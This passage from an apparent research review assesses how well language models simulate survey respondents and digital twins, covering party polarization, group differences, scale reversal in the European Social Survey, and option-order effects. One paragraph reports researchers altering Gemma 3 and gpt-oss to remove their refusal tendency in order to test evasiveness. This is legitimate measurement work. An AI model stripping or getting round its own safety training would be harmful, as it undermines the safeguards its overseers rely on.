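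| Group | Respondents | Average error in support (points) | Questions with the right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy is substantially lower for rarer groups such as Black Republicans, as Shor and colleagues conclude. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted the majority answer for this group on only half of the questions, no better than chance, but its average error was slightly smaller than for white Republicans. Being a Republican may affect the size of the error more than belonging to a rare group.

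The models relied heavily on a respondent's party on every issue. Shor and colleagues also used all 30 answers to place each respondent on a single political scale. On that scale, 26 of the 27 models put Democrats and Republicans farther apart than real people are. The smaller models typically put the parties 2.2 to 2.6 times as far apart as they are, while the largest models and those available only online typically put them about 3.6 times as far apart.

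Shor and colleagues chose the 30 policies partly because they differ in salience (how much attention the public pays to them), in overall support and in how sharply they divide the parties. The researchers do not compare the models' errors by salience or polarization, so it remains open whether the models did better on prominent or polarized issues. That comparison would be a useful test of Morris and Leff's two conditions.

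Irrelevant details of the prompt can also affect the results. When Shor and colleagues put the traits of 200 respondents in 100 different orders, GPT-3.5's support for allowing abortion only after rape or incest or to save the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Some of that range comes from the ordinary randomness of the model's answers. Chen and colleagues measured this randomness separately in Claude Sonnet. Repeating the same US prompt changed 1.1% of its single answers, while reversing the order of the answer options changed 9.8%.

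### Groups that look too much alike

Models can easily exaggerate party differences because Americans write so much about them. They treat other traits less consistently. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested eleven models on two surveys and found that the typical model shrank the differences between groups to about a fifth of their real size. For three in ten differences, a researcher relying on the models' answers would have concluded the groups were less than 5 points apart.

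The direction of the error depended on the trait and the question. On one question, the reference gap between Black and white respondents was 17 points, but seven of the eleven models predicted a gap of 5 points or less even when the prompt included race. The models reversed a difference between religious groups and reproduced or overstated one between income groups, so no single correction could fix all three errors.

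These results conflict with those of Chen and colleagues less directly than they seem to. A model can shrink the gap between groups and still overstate how much of the variation group membership explains, as in the last row of the invented example. But the studies' findings on the gaps themselves still differ, and differences in models, prompts, traits and questions could all contribute.

Predicted differences between demographic groups may run in the wrong direction as well as being too small. The Korean personas in the study by Jang and colleagues were fairly divided on how to protect the environment, but they matched the real order of demographic groups in only 10 of 22 comparisons. Personas aged 60 and over supported the first option least, at 32%. Among real people, 53% of that age group supported it, slightly more than the 49% of those aged 19 to 29.

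In Singapore, demographics made no difference to the synthetic answers on some questions. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 14 traits for each respondent, including age, education, class, ethnicity, language and religion, but nothing about politics. They simulated each person 30 times and asked about eight effects of immigration and 19 moral issues. On seven of the moral questions, including theft, bribery and political violence, every synthetic respondent gave the same answer in every run.

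Here are some of the other moral questions, which people answered on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The GPT-5.4 figures come from the version in which the model got the questions in small batches.

| | People: average | People: standard deviation | GPT-5.4: average | GPT-5.4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Divorce | 4.1 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
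| Abortion | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Death penalty | 4.7 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Parents beating children | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 gave more varied answers about homosexuality because it identified the topic as Singapore's only ongoing moral dispute. But people's answers about the death penalty were just as spread out, and the model's answers had only a fifth of that spread.

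A small spread doesn't have to mean that a model has misjudged the effect of demographics. If every synthetic respondent gave the average answer of people with the same traits, then

standard deviation of the synthetic answers = √η² × standard deviation of the human answers,

where η² is the share of the human variation that those traits explain. A model that predicted every group's average perfectly would keep only 24% of the human spread, as GPT-5.4 did, if demographics explained 0.24², or about 6%, of the variation, which is a plausible figure for moral questions. Conventional predictions shrink too. In the Taiwanese survey, the answers predicted by the regression on demographics had only 38% of the human spread.

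However, GPT-5.4 still made errors in predicting the averages, and these were larger on immigration (0.60 standard deviations) than on moral questions (0.31). On a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), real Singaporeans averaged 0.52 when asked whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, while synthetic ones averaged 1.76. A lack of information about individuals cannot explain an error that large in the overall average, because even a model with no personas could get the average right. Lam and colleagues did not compare demographic groups, so it is unknown whether the remaining differences between synthetic respondents followed the same demographic patterns as those between real Singaporeans.

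## Predicting people from their own earlier answers

Because demographics predict most opinions poorly, researchers have built digital twins that draw on each person's earlier answers or an interview. In the largest test so far, this information made language models somewhat better at telling people apart but hardly improved their predictions of a particular person's answers. Accuracy still varied widely between questions.

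### How researchers build and test a twin

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins, in *Database Report*. In early 2025, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions over three sessions. Of the questions, 279 measured personality, 85 tested reasoning and knowledge, 34 measured economic preferences such as patience and attitudes to risk, and 14 covered demographics. Another 48 came from well-known experiments on biases in judgment, and 40 came from a study of whether people would buy products at given prices.

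A twin of this kind is a long prompt. It contains the questions and the person's answers, about 128,000 characters in all, followed by an instruction to answer a new question as that person would. The model is the same for everyone.

About two weeks after the third session, the participants answered 88 of the questions again. Researchers allow for people's own inconsistency by dividing the twin's accuracy by the participants' test-retest consistency, which is how well people's second answers match their first:

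relative accuracy = twin's accuracy / people's test-retest consistency.

In the first test of these twins, accuracy was 72% and relative accuracy was 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%.

Relative accuracy can be high even when a twin has learned little about the person. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a twin gets 68% right, its relative accuracy is 85%. But if giving everyone the most common answer is right 60% of the time, that method already reaches 75%. A twin can even exceed people's test-retest consistency by always predicting each person's most likely answer.

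### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The studies covered topics such as misinformation, online privacy, hiring algorithms and luxury sweaters. The researchers registered the studies, 164 outcomes and their main measures of accuracy in advance, so they could not pick the most striking results afterwards. *Science Advances* has since published the work, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

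GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answered every question as each participant's twin. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between twin and human answers as a fraction of the scale's range. An average gap of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 gives an accuracy of 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between twin and human answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

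| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average gap on a seven-point scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 2.2 points | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 1.5 | 0.20 |

(The third column follows from the second. The model without personal information has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

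The earlier answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, which is not statistically significant. They did raise the correlation, but only to 0.20, which means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

Predictions can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate, as in an example from Peng and colleagues. One person rates their lack of control over life at 2 out of 7, and another with the same demographics rates it at 4. Demographic personas might predict 3 for both people, while digital twins might predict 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Both sets of predictions are off by one point for each person, but only the twins reproduce the difference between the two people.

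People's inconsistency can't explain much of the low correlation. If someone's answers vary randomly around a stable opinion, then

highest possible correlation = √(correlation between first and second answers).

One scale in the new studies measures how much people like minimalism. People's answers to it four and a half months apart had a correlation of 0.75, so the correlation between a twin's predictions and a person's answers could be as high as 0.87. Peng and colleagues have no correlation between repeated answers for most of their outcomes, but even if it were only 0.5, the limit would be 0.71.

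More importantly, the earlier answers contained little information about the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional machine learning method, to predict 106 of the outcomes from the same personal information. Unlike the twins, it could also learn from other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even when it was trained on 650 participants, its average correlation stayed below 0.29.

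The language model did fairly well by this standard. Its twins achieved the same correlation as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, even though the model was given no one's answers to the new question. But their accuracy only matched that of XGBoost trained on about 75 people.

Changing the model or the prompt did not help much. The best version used GPT-4.1 at its least random setting and reached a correlation of 0.23 and an accuracy of 0.752. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500 did no better. Summaries about a tenth as long as each person's full record of answers worked about as well as the full record. All these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, but better models could not recover information that the earlier answers lack.

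### The spread across outcomes

The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and statistically significant for 97. These examples give an idea of the range:

| Outcome | How well twins matched their humans |
|---|---|
| Feeling a lack of control, after a writing exercise | Correlation of 0.56 |
| Choosing a green energy supplier | 69% correct, compared with 50% by chance |
| Choosing between two products | 58% correct, compared with 50% by chance |
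| Becoming or remaining an organ donor | 58% correct, compared with 50% by chance |
| How far advertising practices violate privacy | Almost no correlation |
| How creative an idea is | No significant correlation |

The twins did better on the privacy question as a group. They ranked the advertising practices in much the same order as people did, although they could not predict which people objected most. Their average ratings of how fair it is to target advertisements by demographics were also close to people's.

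Some of the largest errors concerned facts about people's lives that a personality test does little to predict. Almost every twin answered that the father of the person it represented had only finished high school. For luxury products, 26% of twins answered that they owned some, compared with 54% of the people they represented.

Using a regression, Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' correlations were higher on questions about thinking skills, personality, conflict and people's dealings with technology. They were lower on political questions, questions that asked for a positive or negative judgment, and questions where one answer was more socially desirable than the others.

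The poor result for politics doesn't necessarily contradict the omnibus survey, in which GPT-5.2 predicted political questions best, because Morris and Leff measured the topline and Peng and colleagues measured differences between individuals. The new studies also had only 12 political outcomes, including some on unusual subjects, such as opinions of someone who donates to both parties. Those answers may depend much less on party than approval of a president does.

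### Five ways the twins differed from people

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the errors, which they call insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological biases and hyper-rationality. They did not preregister this part of the analysis, so it is more tentative than the main results.

Insufficient individuation means that the twins were too similar to one another and to the model given no personal information. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 17.5% of the scale's length away from that model's answer, but 25.2% away from the answer of the person the twin represented.

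Peng and colleagues suggest that future twins' answers should vary as much as people's do. This makes sense for simulating a population, but the most accurate predictions of individuals vary less than people's answers. If predictions and answers correlate at 0.20, the most accurate predictions would have only a fifth of the human spread.

The evidence for stereotyping is that the twins' answers were closest to those of personas based on demographics alone, at a distance of 13.2% of the scale. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the twins' prompts contained the same demographics. The other answers may also have added little, since XGBoost gained hardly any accuracy from them either. In a clearer example, from a study of hidden fees, the twins exaggerated how strongly liberals supported government regulation.

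Representation bias is a difference in accuracy between groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The lack of variety in the twins' answers may partly explain the result for political moderates, because answers near the middle of a scale tend to be closer to moderate people's answers.

The twins' ideological biases were politically mixed. The twins were more likely than the people they represented to answer that others are fair and trustworthy. Their answers also showed more willingness to pay taxes for better health care, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, reports that richer persona descriptions can shift results in a progressive direction, so adding information may increase ideological bias.

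Hyper-rationality means the twins' answers were better informed and more logical than people's. For example, their answers showed far more knowledge of hidden fees. People in the new studies also showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular, but the twins did not.

In famous experiments, however, the twins sometimes showed a bias that the people did not. In a famous organ donation scenario, some participants start as donors and can opt out, while others have to opt in. Of the people who started as donors, 61% stayed donors, compared with 59% of people across both versions who chose to be donors. For the twins, the figures were 88% and 71%. In a less familiar scenario about green energy, only the people showed a clear tendency to keep the default.

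GPT-4.1 had probably learned the published result of the organ donation experiment. The twins made a similar error in an experiment on misinformation. Earlier research had found that reminding people about accuracy makes them share fewer false headlines relative to true ones. The twins followed that pattern, but the reminders had no reliable effect on the people themselves, perhaps because the headlines in this experiment were meant to be entertaining.

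### Why interview-based agents scored higher

Park and colleagues reported a much more encouraging result in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). According to IBM's *Meet your AI twin*, they interviewed 1,052 people, chosen to reflect the US population, for about two hours each. A language model then used the transcripts to answer the General Social Survey as each person. Toubia and colleagues report that the model replicated people's answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own answers two weeks later.

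This does not necessarily conflict with a correlation of 0.20. The Columbia twins had a similar relative accuracy, 88%, in their first test. Their raw accuracy was 72% in that test and about 75% in the 19 new studies, so they did not get worse. Peng and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion mainly because they added baselines and measured differences between people.

To see how much the baselines matter, suppose people's test-retest consistency on the new questions was 82%, as in the first test. The twins would then score 91% in relative accuracy, but so would demographic personas. The model without any personal information would score 90%, and random answers 77%. Park and colleagues' test used different questions, so its baselines would be different.

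The two studies also calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared the answers to different questions within each person, while Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question. In this invented example, three people rate their trust in three groups from 1 to 7, and every twin gives the average answer:

| | Doctors | Banks | Politicians | Correlation with the twin, across questions |
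|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Carla | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Every twin | 6 | 4 | 2 | – |

The twins contain no information about Anna, Ben or Carla, but the correlations across questions are very high because everybody trusts doctors more than politicians. The twins' answers don't vary across people, so they cannot be used to identify who trusts banks the most. Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero in such cases.

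A researcher who wants to know which customers will buy a product, or which voters will support a candidate, needs the correlation across people. The correlation across questions is more useful for judging whether a twin gives a believable overall picture of one person.

The questions in Park and colleagues' test may also have been easier. The General Social Survey is decades old and widely discussed, so a model may have learned a lot about typical answers from its training text. The interviews about people's lives may have covered the same subjects as the survey. Peng and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check how much the two overlapped, because the transcripts are not public.

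Interviews could still be better than questionnaires at capturing what matters to a person. Comparing these two studies can't settle the question, because they also differ in their participants, questions and measures. A fair test would build two twins of each person, one from an interview and one from a questionnaire, and have both answer the same new questions.

### Topics that are hard for any predictor

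When a twin predicts a topic badly, either the person's other answers contain too little information about that topic or the language model fails to use the information that is there. The Taiwanese election survey helps to separate these explanations. Ku and colleagues used 42 questions that 1,206 people answered after the January 2024 elections. They gave the models each person's answers to up to 28 of the questions and had them predict the answers to the other 14.

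The prompt gave the model a lot of relevant information. For each of the 14 questions, at least one of the 28 dealt with a related subject, and the prompt also included the percentage of the population that chose each answer. The model was compared with a random forest, a conventional method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest used the same personal answers but also learned from other respondents how those answers related to the 14 questions.

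The random forest predicted 58.3% of answers correctly, compared with 52.1% for the best language model, Qwen3.5. The table shows the average of the three language models.

| Subject | Answer options | Language models (% correct) | Random forest (% correct) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 5 | 67.2 | 66.3 | −0.9 |
| Government's handling of COVID-19 | 4 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 3.1 |
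| Whether officials care what people think | 4 | 60.7 | 65.6 | 4.9 |
| Trust in the executive and in parties | 4 | 60.4 | 64.4 | 4.0 |
| Trend in relations with China | 3 | 58.6 | 70.5 | 11.9 |
| Whether government wastes taxes | 4 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 4.9 |
| Satisfaction with health care | 4 | 57.8 | 64.3 | 6.5 |
| Interest in the presidential election | 4 | 51.5 | 59.5 | 8.0 |
| Support for a strong, unchecked leader | 5 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 4.0 |
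| Economic outlook | 5 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 7.2 |
| Liking for the governing party | 11 | 29.5 | 40.8 | 11.3 |
| Liking for the candidate Hou Yu-ih | 11 | 24.7 | 33.4 | 8.7 |
| Independence or unification | 11 | 23.3 | 56.1 | 32.8 |

Support for a strong leader and views of the economic outlook were relatively hard for both methods to predict. How much people liked a candidate or party was harder still, partly because the questions used eleven-point scales. The random forest's low scores suggest that a better language model might not improve much on these questions without different information about each person.

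Only the language models failed on the independence question, which accounts for about 30% of their total shortfall across the 14 questions. The gap was also large for the question on the trend in relations with China, although the random forest predicted its answers most accurately. Both questions concern Taiwan's relationship with China, so the language models may have learned the links between Taiwanese opinions less well than more general political patterns.

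Ku and colleagues suggest that the independence scale is hard to predict because it covers several issues. But the random forest did well on the same scale, probably because many people gave the same few answers, perhaps around the midpoint. The language models had the population percentages but still predicted those answers too rarely. Two of the three spread their answers more widely than people did.

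Safety training might also have made the models evasive on such a sensitive subject. To test this, Ku and colleagues altered the models to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Accuracy on the independence question rose from 12.0% to 18.5% for Google's Gemma 3 but fell from 28.2% to 18.6% for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so safety training can't be the general explanation.

Ku and colleagues conclude that partisan attitudes are the easiest to predict, but their 67% accuracy figure comes from the single question on welfare. The models correctly predicted only 29.5% of answers about liking for the governing party, which is also a partisan attitude. The number of answer options may therefore explain the ranking just as well as the subject does. It would help to compare the models' accuracy on each question with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, but Ku and colleagues report that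 baseline only as an average.

The language models also seem further from the random forest after accounting for the average baseline. Qwen3.5 reached 89% of the random forest's accuracy, but giving everyone the most common answer would have reached 80%. The random forest gained 11.7 points over the most common answer, and Qwen3.5 gained 5.5, just under half as much.

The random forest's answers, like those of the regression on demographics, varied less than people's. They had 72% of the human spread on average, compared with 84% for Qwen3.5, 85% for gpt-oss and 67% for Gemma 3. On support for a strong leader, they had only 20%, less than any language model's answers.

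### New questions that resemble old ones

The random forest's main advantage was that it was trained on other people's answers to the question it had to predict. Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys*, first released in 2023, is an early example of giving a language model the same advantage, by fine-tuning it on survey data. The model filled in missing answers well when other people had answered the question, but it did worse on questions that nobody in its training data had answered. Although the model is now several generations old, a company with a completely new question still has this problem.

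A model can predict a person's answer well, even without other people's answers, if the new question closely resembles one the person has already answered. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested how much of a model's success might come from such similarities. They used 22 questions about automated cars and 21 about light electric vehicles. Some were almost paraphrases of each other, such as whether people intend to use an automated car and whether they plan to use one once it is available.

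Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small received 20%, 50% or 80% of each person's answers and predicted the rest. The researchers compared them with a much simpler method that only measures similarity in meaning. This method:

1. turns each known answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that I intend to use an automated car";
2. turns every possible answer to the new question into a sentence as well;
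3. converts all the sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning;
4. chooses the possible answer whose numbers are closest to those of any known answer.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large misses more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. With half the answers known, the simple method scored between 0.34 and 0.41 on the two surveys, depending on how it represented meaning. In a smaller check with 100 respondents, the language models scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Similar wording could therefore account for a good part of the models' success, though not all of it.

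The language models always beat the simple method on the automated cars survey. On the light electric vehicles survey, they had no clear advantage when given only 20% of the answers (about four questions), and every method did poorly. Raising the share to 50% improved all three models on both surveys. Raising it further to 80% clearly helped only Gemini, and only on light electric vehicles.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the relationships between questions in the completed data matched those in the real data. With 20% of the answers known, the simple method did slightly better than the language models on light electric vehicles, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 compared with 0.87 to 0.91. The language models did much better on automated cars, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 compared with 0.71 to 0.74.

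One possible reason for the difference between the surveys is that the data on automated cars are public. The models may have seen them in training, or learned from the many similar studies of the subject. The data on light electric vehicles are private, and the subject is more specialized. Two surveys are too few to tell whether prior exposure, the subject or the particular questions made the difference.

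Each model's predictions for certain questions were consistently too high or too low, whether it was given 20% or 80% of a person's other answers.

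## Answer scales and country comparisons in the European Social Survey

A model that misreads a question's answer scale can get that question consistently wrong. The clearest example is in Wang (2026), *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, which tested a model on 42 questions from the European Social Survey (ESS), with 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. The personas had 20 traits, including country, age, education, income and political position, and the model had to answer with a single number.

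Wang used two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The size of their errors is therefore weak evidence of how large the errors of the strongest models of December 2026 would be, but the causes are worth checking for in any model. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for Qwen, the more accurate of the two.

For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the model's average answers and the human averages across the 30 countries. A negative correlation means that the model tends to rank the countries in reverse order. The median correlation was 0.44, but individual questions had correlations from −0.82 to +0.82. The correlations for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system were all close to 0.80. They were negative for people's health, their household income and how safe they feel walking alone after dark.

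Wang also reports a correlation of 0.82 for all questions and countries pooled together, as an example of a misleading figure. These invented averages show why it misleads:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question on a scale of 0–10, people | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Question on a scale of 0–10, model | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Question on a scale of 1–4, people | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
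| Question on a scale of 1–4, model | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The model ranks the countries in reverse order on both questions, yet the correlation over all six pairs of averages is 0.84. The correlation is high only because both people's and models' answers tend to be larger numbers on a 0–10 scale than on a 1–4 scale.

### Reading a scale backwards

One ESS question asks whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. An answer of 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", so the most tolerant countries have the lowest averages. The question is reverse-coded, meaning that its numeric scale runs against its wording. Human respondents see a card explaining what the numbers mean, but the model's prompt gave only the range, 1–5.

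Suppose people average 1.5 in a tolerant country and 3.0 in a less tolerant one. A model that has learned both averages but treats 5 as the strongest agreement will answer 4.5 and 3.0, wrongly ranking the second country as more tolerant. The actual correlation on this question was −0.82, the lowest of all.

The model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions, 10 of which were among the 13 reverse-coded ones. The other asked whether European unification should go further or has already gone too far, a scale with no naturally high end. Scale direction alone explained 66% of the variance in the correlations.

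The differences between topics are therefore hard to interpret. Health, safety and household income had one question each, and all three were reverse-coded. All seven questions about trust in institutions used a scale from 0 to 10 on which a higher number meant more trust. If the model only had trouble with reversed scales, the results would look much the same as if it understood trust better than health.

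Two other results suggest that the model often applied the right information in the wrong direction. Including the country's name in an otherwise full persona improved the ranking on only one of the 13 reverse-coded questions, compared with 27 of the 29 others. An earlier version of the personas also included information that overlapped with seven of the questions, such as the person's health. The model's answers about health matched people's own answers less well with this information (a correlation of −0.33) than without it (−0.09).

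Wang then tested the explanation directly by naming the two ends of the scale in words. This experiment used 22 questions, including 12 of the reverse-coded ones, and varied both the labels and the country name. Without labels, the country name helped on ordinary questions and did harm on reverse-coded ones. With labels, it helped on all the ordinary questions and on eight of the ten reverse-coded ones in the main comparison. (Wang left out two because the model gave almost everybody the same answer.)

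The labels closed the gap between ordinary and reverse-coded questions. Without labels, the country name improved correlations for ordinary questions by 0.39 more than for reverse-coded ones, on a transformed scale that makes differences between correlations comparable. With labels, the difference was −0.03. Llama showed the same pattern. Two questions accounted for much of the change, and without them the labels narrowed the gap but did not close it.

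The median correlation on these 22 questions was 0.65 with labels and 0.32 without them. The improvement across all 42 questions would probably be smaller, because a smaller share of them is reverse-coded.

An apparent difference between topics can thus come from the answer format, such as the number of options, as may have happened in the omnibus survey. Wang suggests that benchmarks may disagree partly because they present scales differently. Even without the reverse-coded questions, performance was uneven, because the model did better when the real differences between countries were larger. Wang's tentative explanation is that models learn what people write about a country, such as how far its citizens trust politicians, and learn less about how residents describe their own lives. But researchers cannot use the questions about health, safety and income to test this idea until they give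 the model labels for those scales.

Models can usually identify a scale's direction when the wording provides it. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) used a language model to classify the direction of 56 survey questions from their wording, and the results agreed with human coding on 52. A larger model might guess the direction of an unlabeled scale correctly more often, or might have learned it in training from the survey's documentation, but including the labels in the prompt is simpler and safer.

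### What the country name contributed

To find out which details helped the model rank countries, Wang started with personas that included only gender, age and year of birth, which gave a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone did just as well. The full 20-trait persona reached only 0.44. Political and socioeconomic details worsened the ranking when added to the short persona, and household income accounted for most of the socioeconomic effect.

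Wang also gave every persona the name of a wrong country. On questions that were not reverse-coded, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right country name, 0.40 with no country name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The correlation without a country name is so high because the persona's other traits hint at the country. A simple classifier could identify the right country from those traits 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

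Wang concludes that the model applies one general assumption to each country and barely adjusts it for the individual. The experiment cannot show whether this assumption comes from real survey results or national stereotypes, since either could produce a roughly correct ranking.

Within countries, the model's answers were almost unrelated to people's answers. The median correlation was at most 0.03, while a regression on five demographic traits, fitted to the human answers, reached 0.21. About 95% of the variation in the model's answers within a country was random variation between runs. Labeling the scale raised the median correlation on the 22 questions from 0.01 to 0.08.

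The question about how people feel about their household income was the easiest to predict from demographics, with a correlation of 0.47. The language model's predictions had a correlation of −0.15, even though it was given each person's income bracket. Reversed scales explain part of this failure too.

A simple average of the human results from neighboring countries was more accurate than the model:

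| | Median correlation across countries | Typical error on a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full persona | 0.44 | 1.8 points |
| Average of neighboring countries | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Region and national income per person | 0.62 | 0.5 |

(The errors are Wang's, converted from fractions of the scale.)

The average of the neighbors had the smaller error on 41 of the 42 questions. Like the lookup table in the test by Chen and colleagues, it has the advantage of using human answers to the same question, so its scale direction is always right. Its lead in ranking countries is also uncertain, because labels might have put the model ahead. Given only the country name, the model scored 0.52, and two identical runs typically differed by 0.06 on a question.

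The model was much further behind in predicting the averages themselves. Its answers were too high on average in every country, by 0.4 scale points in Finland and 1.4 in Bulgaria, and the differences it predicted between countries were only 28% as large as the real ones. For a question that the ESS already asks in nearby countries, researchers have no reason to prefer this model.

Naming the country may also help less when a model predicts percentages within a single country. In the Korean study, Jang and colleagues measured an average gap of 41 points when GPT-6-sol had no persona and 39 when they told it only that it was a Korean citizen. Giving it four demographic traits reduced the gap to 30.

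### Trust in Chilean institutions

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) simulated a Chilean survey, and trust was also the best-predicted subject there. The human answers came from the Centro de Estudios Públicos (CEP), a research institute. They are a good benchmark because, according to CEP's *Manual del Usuario* (2024), interviewers spoke face to face with 1,482 people, 61% of those selected at random. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 16 questions, ten of them about confidence in institutions.

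The paper reports accuracy above 0.90 on trust questions, but accuracy exceeded that level for only one of the ten institutions, political parties. Three of the four models had an accuracy of 0.940 on this question, and all their other scores were also identical, so they very likely gave the same answers.

The scores can be checked against a model that gives everyone the same answer. If a share s of people chose that answer, then

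accuracy = s, precision = s², and F1 = 2s² / (1 + s).

For each possible answer, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are correct. F1 combines precision with the share of people who gave that answer whose answer the model predicted correctly. Both scores are averages over the possible answers, weighted by how many people chose each one.

| | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
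|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.940 | 0.883 | 0.911 |
| The same answer for everyone, s = 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| Congress: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0.893 | 0.797 | 0.842 |
| The same answer for everyone, s = 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.797 | 0.843 |

The scores match to within rounding, so these models almost certainly gave one answer for every persona. El Sur's *CEP* (2024), a newspaper report on the same survey, says that only 4% of Chileans had a positive view of political parties and 8% had one of Congress. The question had four options, so an answer shared by 94% probably combines "low confidence" and "no confidence". An accuracy of 0.94 therefore means that 94% of people distrust parties and that the models correctly predicted distrust as the usual answer.

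González-Bustamante and colleagues used F1 partly because accuracy can mislead when one answer dominates. But weighted F1 has the same weakness, as the formula shows. If a model always gave the more common of two answers, the unweighted average of its accuracy on each answer would be only 50%.

Institutions on which Chileans are more evenly divided would be a harder test. About 57% had a positive view of the national police, 51% of the armed forces and 45% of radio stations. None of the three appears among the 15 best combinations of model and question, which cover only political parties, Congress, the courts, the government and television. On a five-option question about the state of the economy, the 13 models in a preliminary test were right between 44% and 55% of the time.

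The high scores for trust in Chile and in the ESS therefore do not confirm each other, because always giving the same answer scores well in Chile but could not reproduce the order of the 30 countries in the ESS.

### The order of options and the wording of questions

Human answers also depend on how a survey presents its questions. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked half its respondents about Bill Clinton before Al Gore and the other half about Gore first, and the two halves answered differently. Early tests found that models were sensitive to such changes too. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent human-like pattern in how models reacted to changes of wording. The same year, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the order and labels of the options strongly affected models' answers,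 and that after correcting for this, the answers were split nearly evenly among the options.

A simple correction for order bias is to show the options in both orders and average the results. Suppose a model would choose "support" for a policy 60% of the time without this bias, but is 10 points more likely to choose whichever option comes first. It chooses "support" 70% of the time when that option comes first and 50% when it comes second, so the average is the correct 60%. But if the model always picks the first option, the average is 50% whatever the question is about, so it gives no information about how the model would answer without the bias.

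The effect of answer order varies greatly between models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a very small model, by 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale, about a fifth of its range. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested newer models and found that they favored the first option by only 2 points on average. GPT-5-mini was an exception, favoring the last option by 23 points on yes-or-no questions but the first by 16 points when it had to restate its view more freely.

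*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three small open models did much worse with two-point scales but gave fairly stable results with scales of four or more points.

Better formats don't remove every error. In the Korean study, Jang and colleagues wrote out both positions in plain sentences, without numbers or labels, and showed them in random order, but GPT-6-sol still made large errors. The errors also appeared with the original questionnaires.

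People tend to agree with statements whatever they are about, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it, mostly on questions about legal texts and without personas. He concluded that in English they lean towards "no" instead, but the published counts suggest a different conclusion. Each model answered separately whether it agreed with a claim and whether it disagreed with it. A consistent respondent answers "no" to exactly one of these questions, so the two shares of "no" answers should add up to 100%.

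| | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
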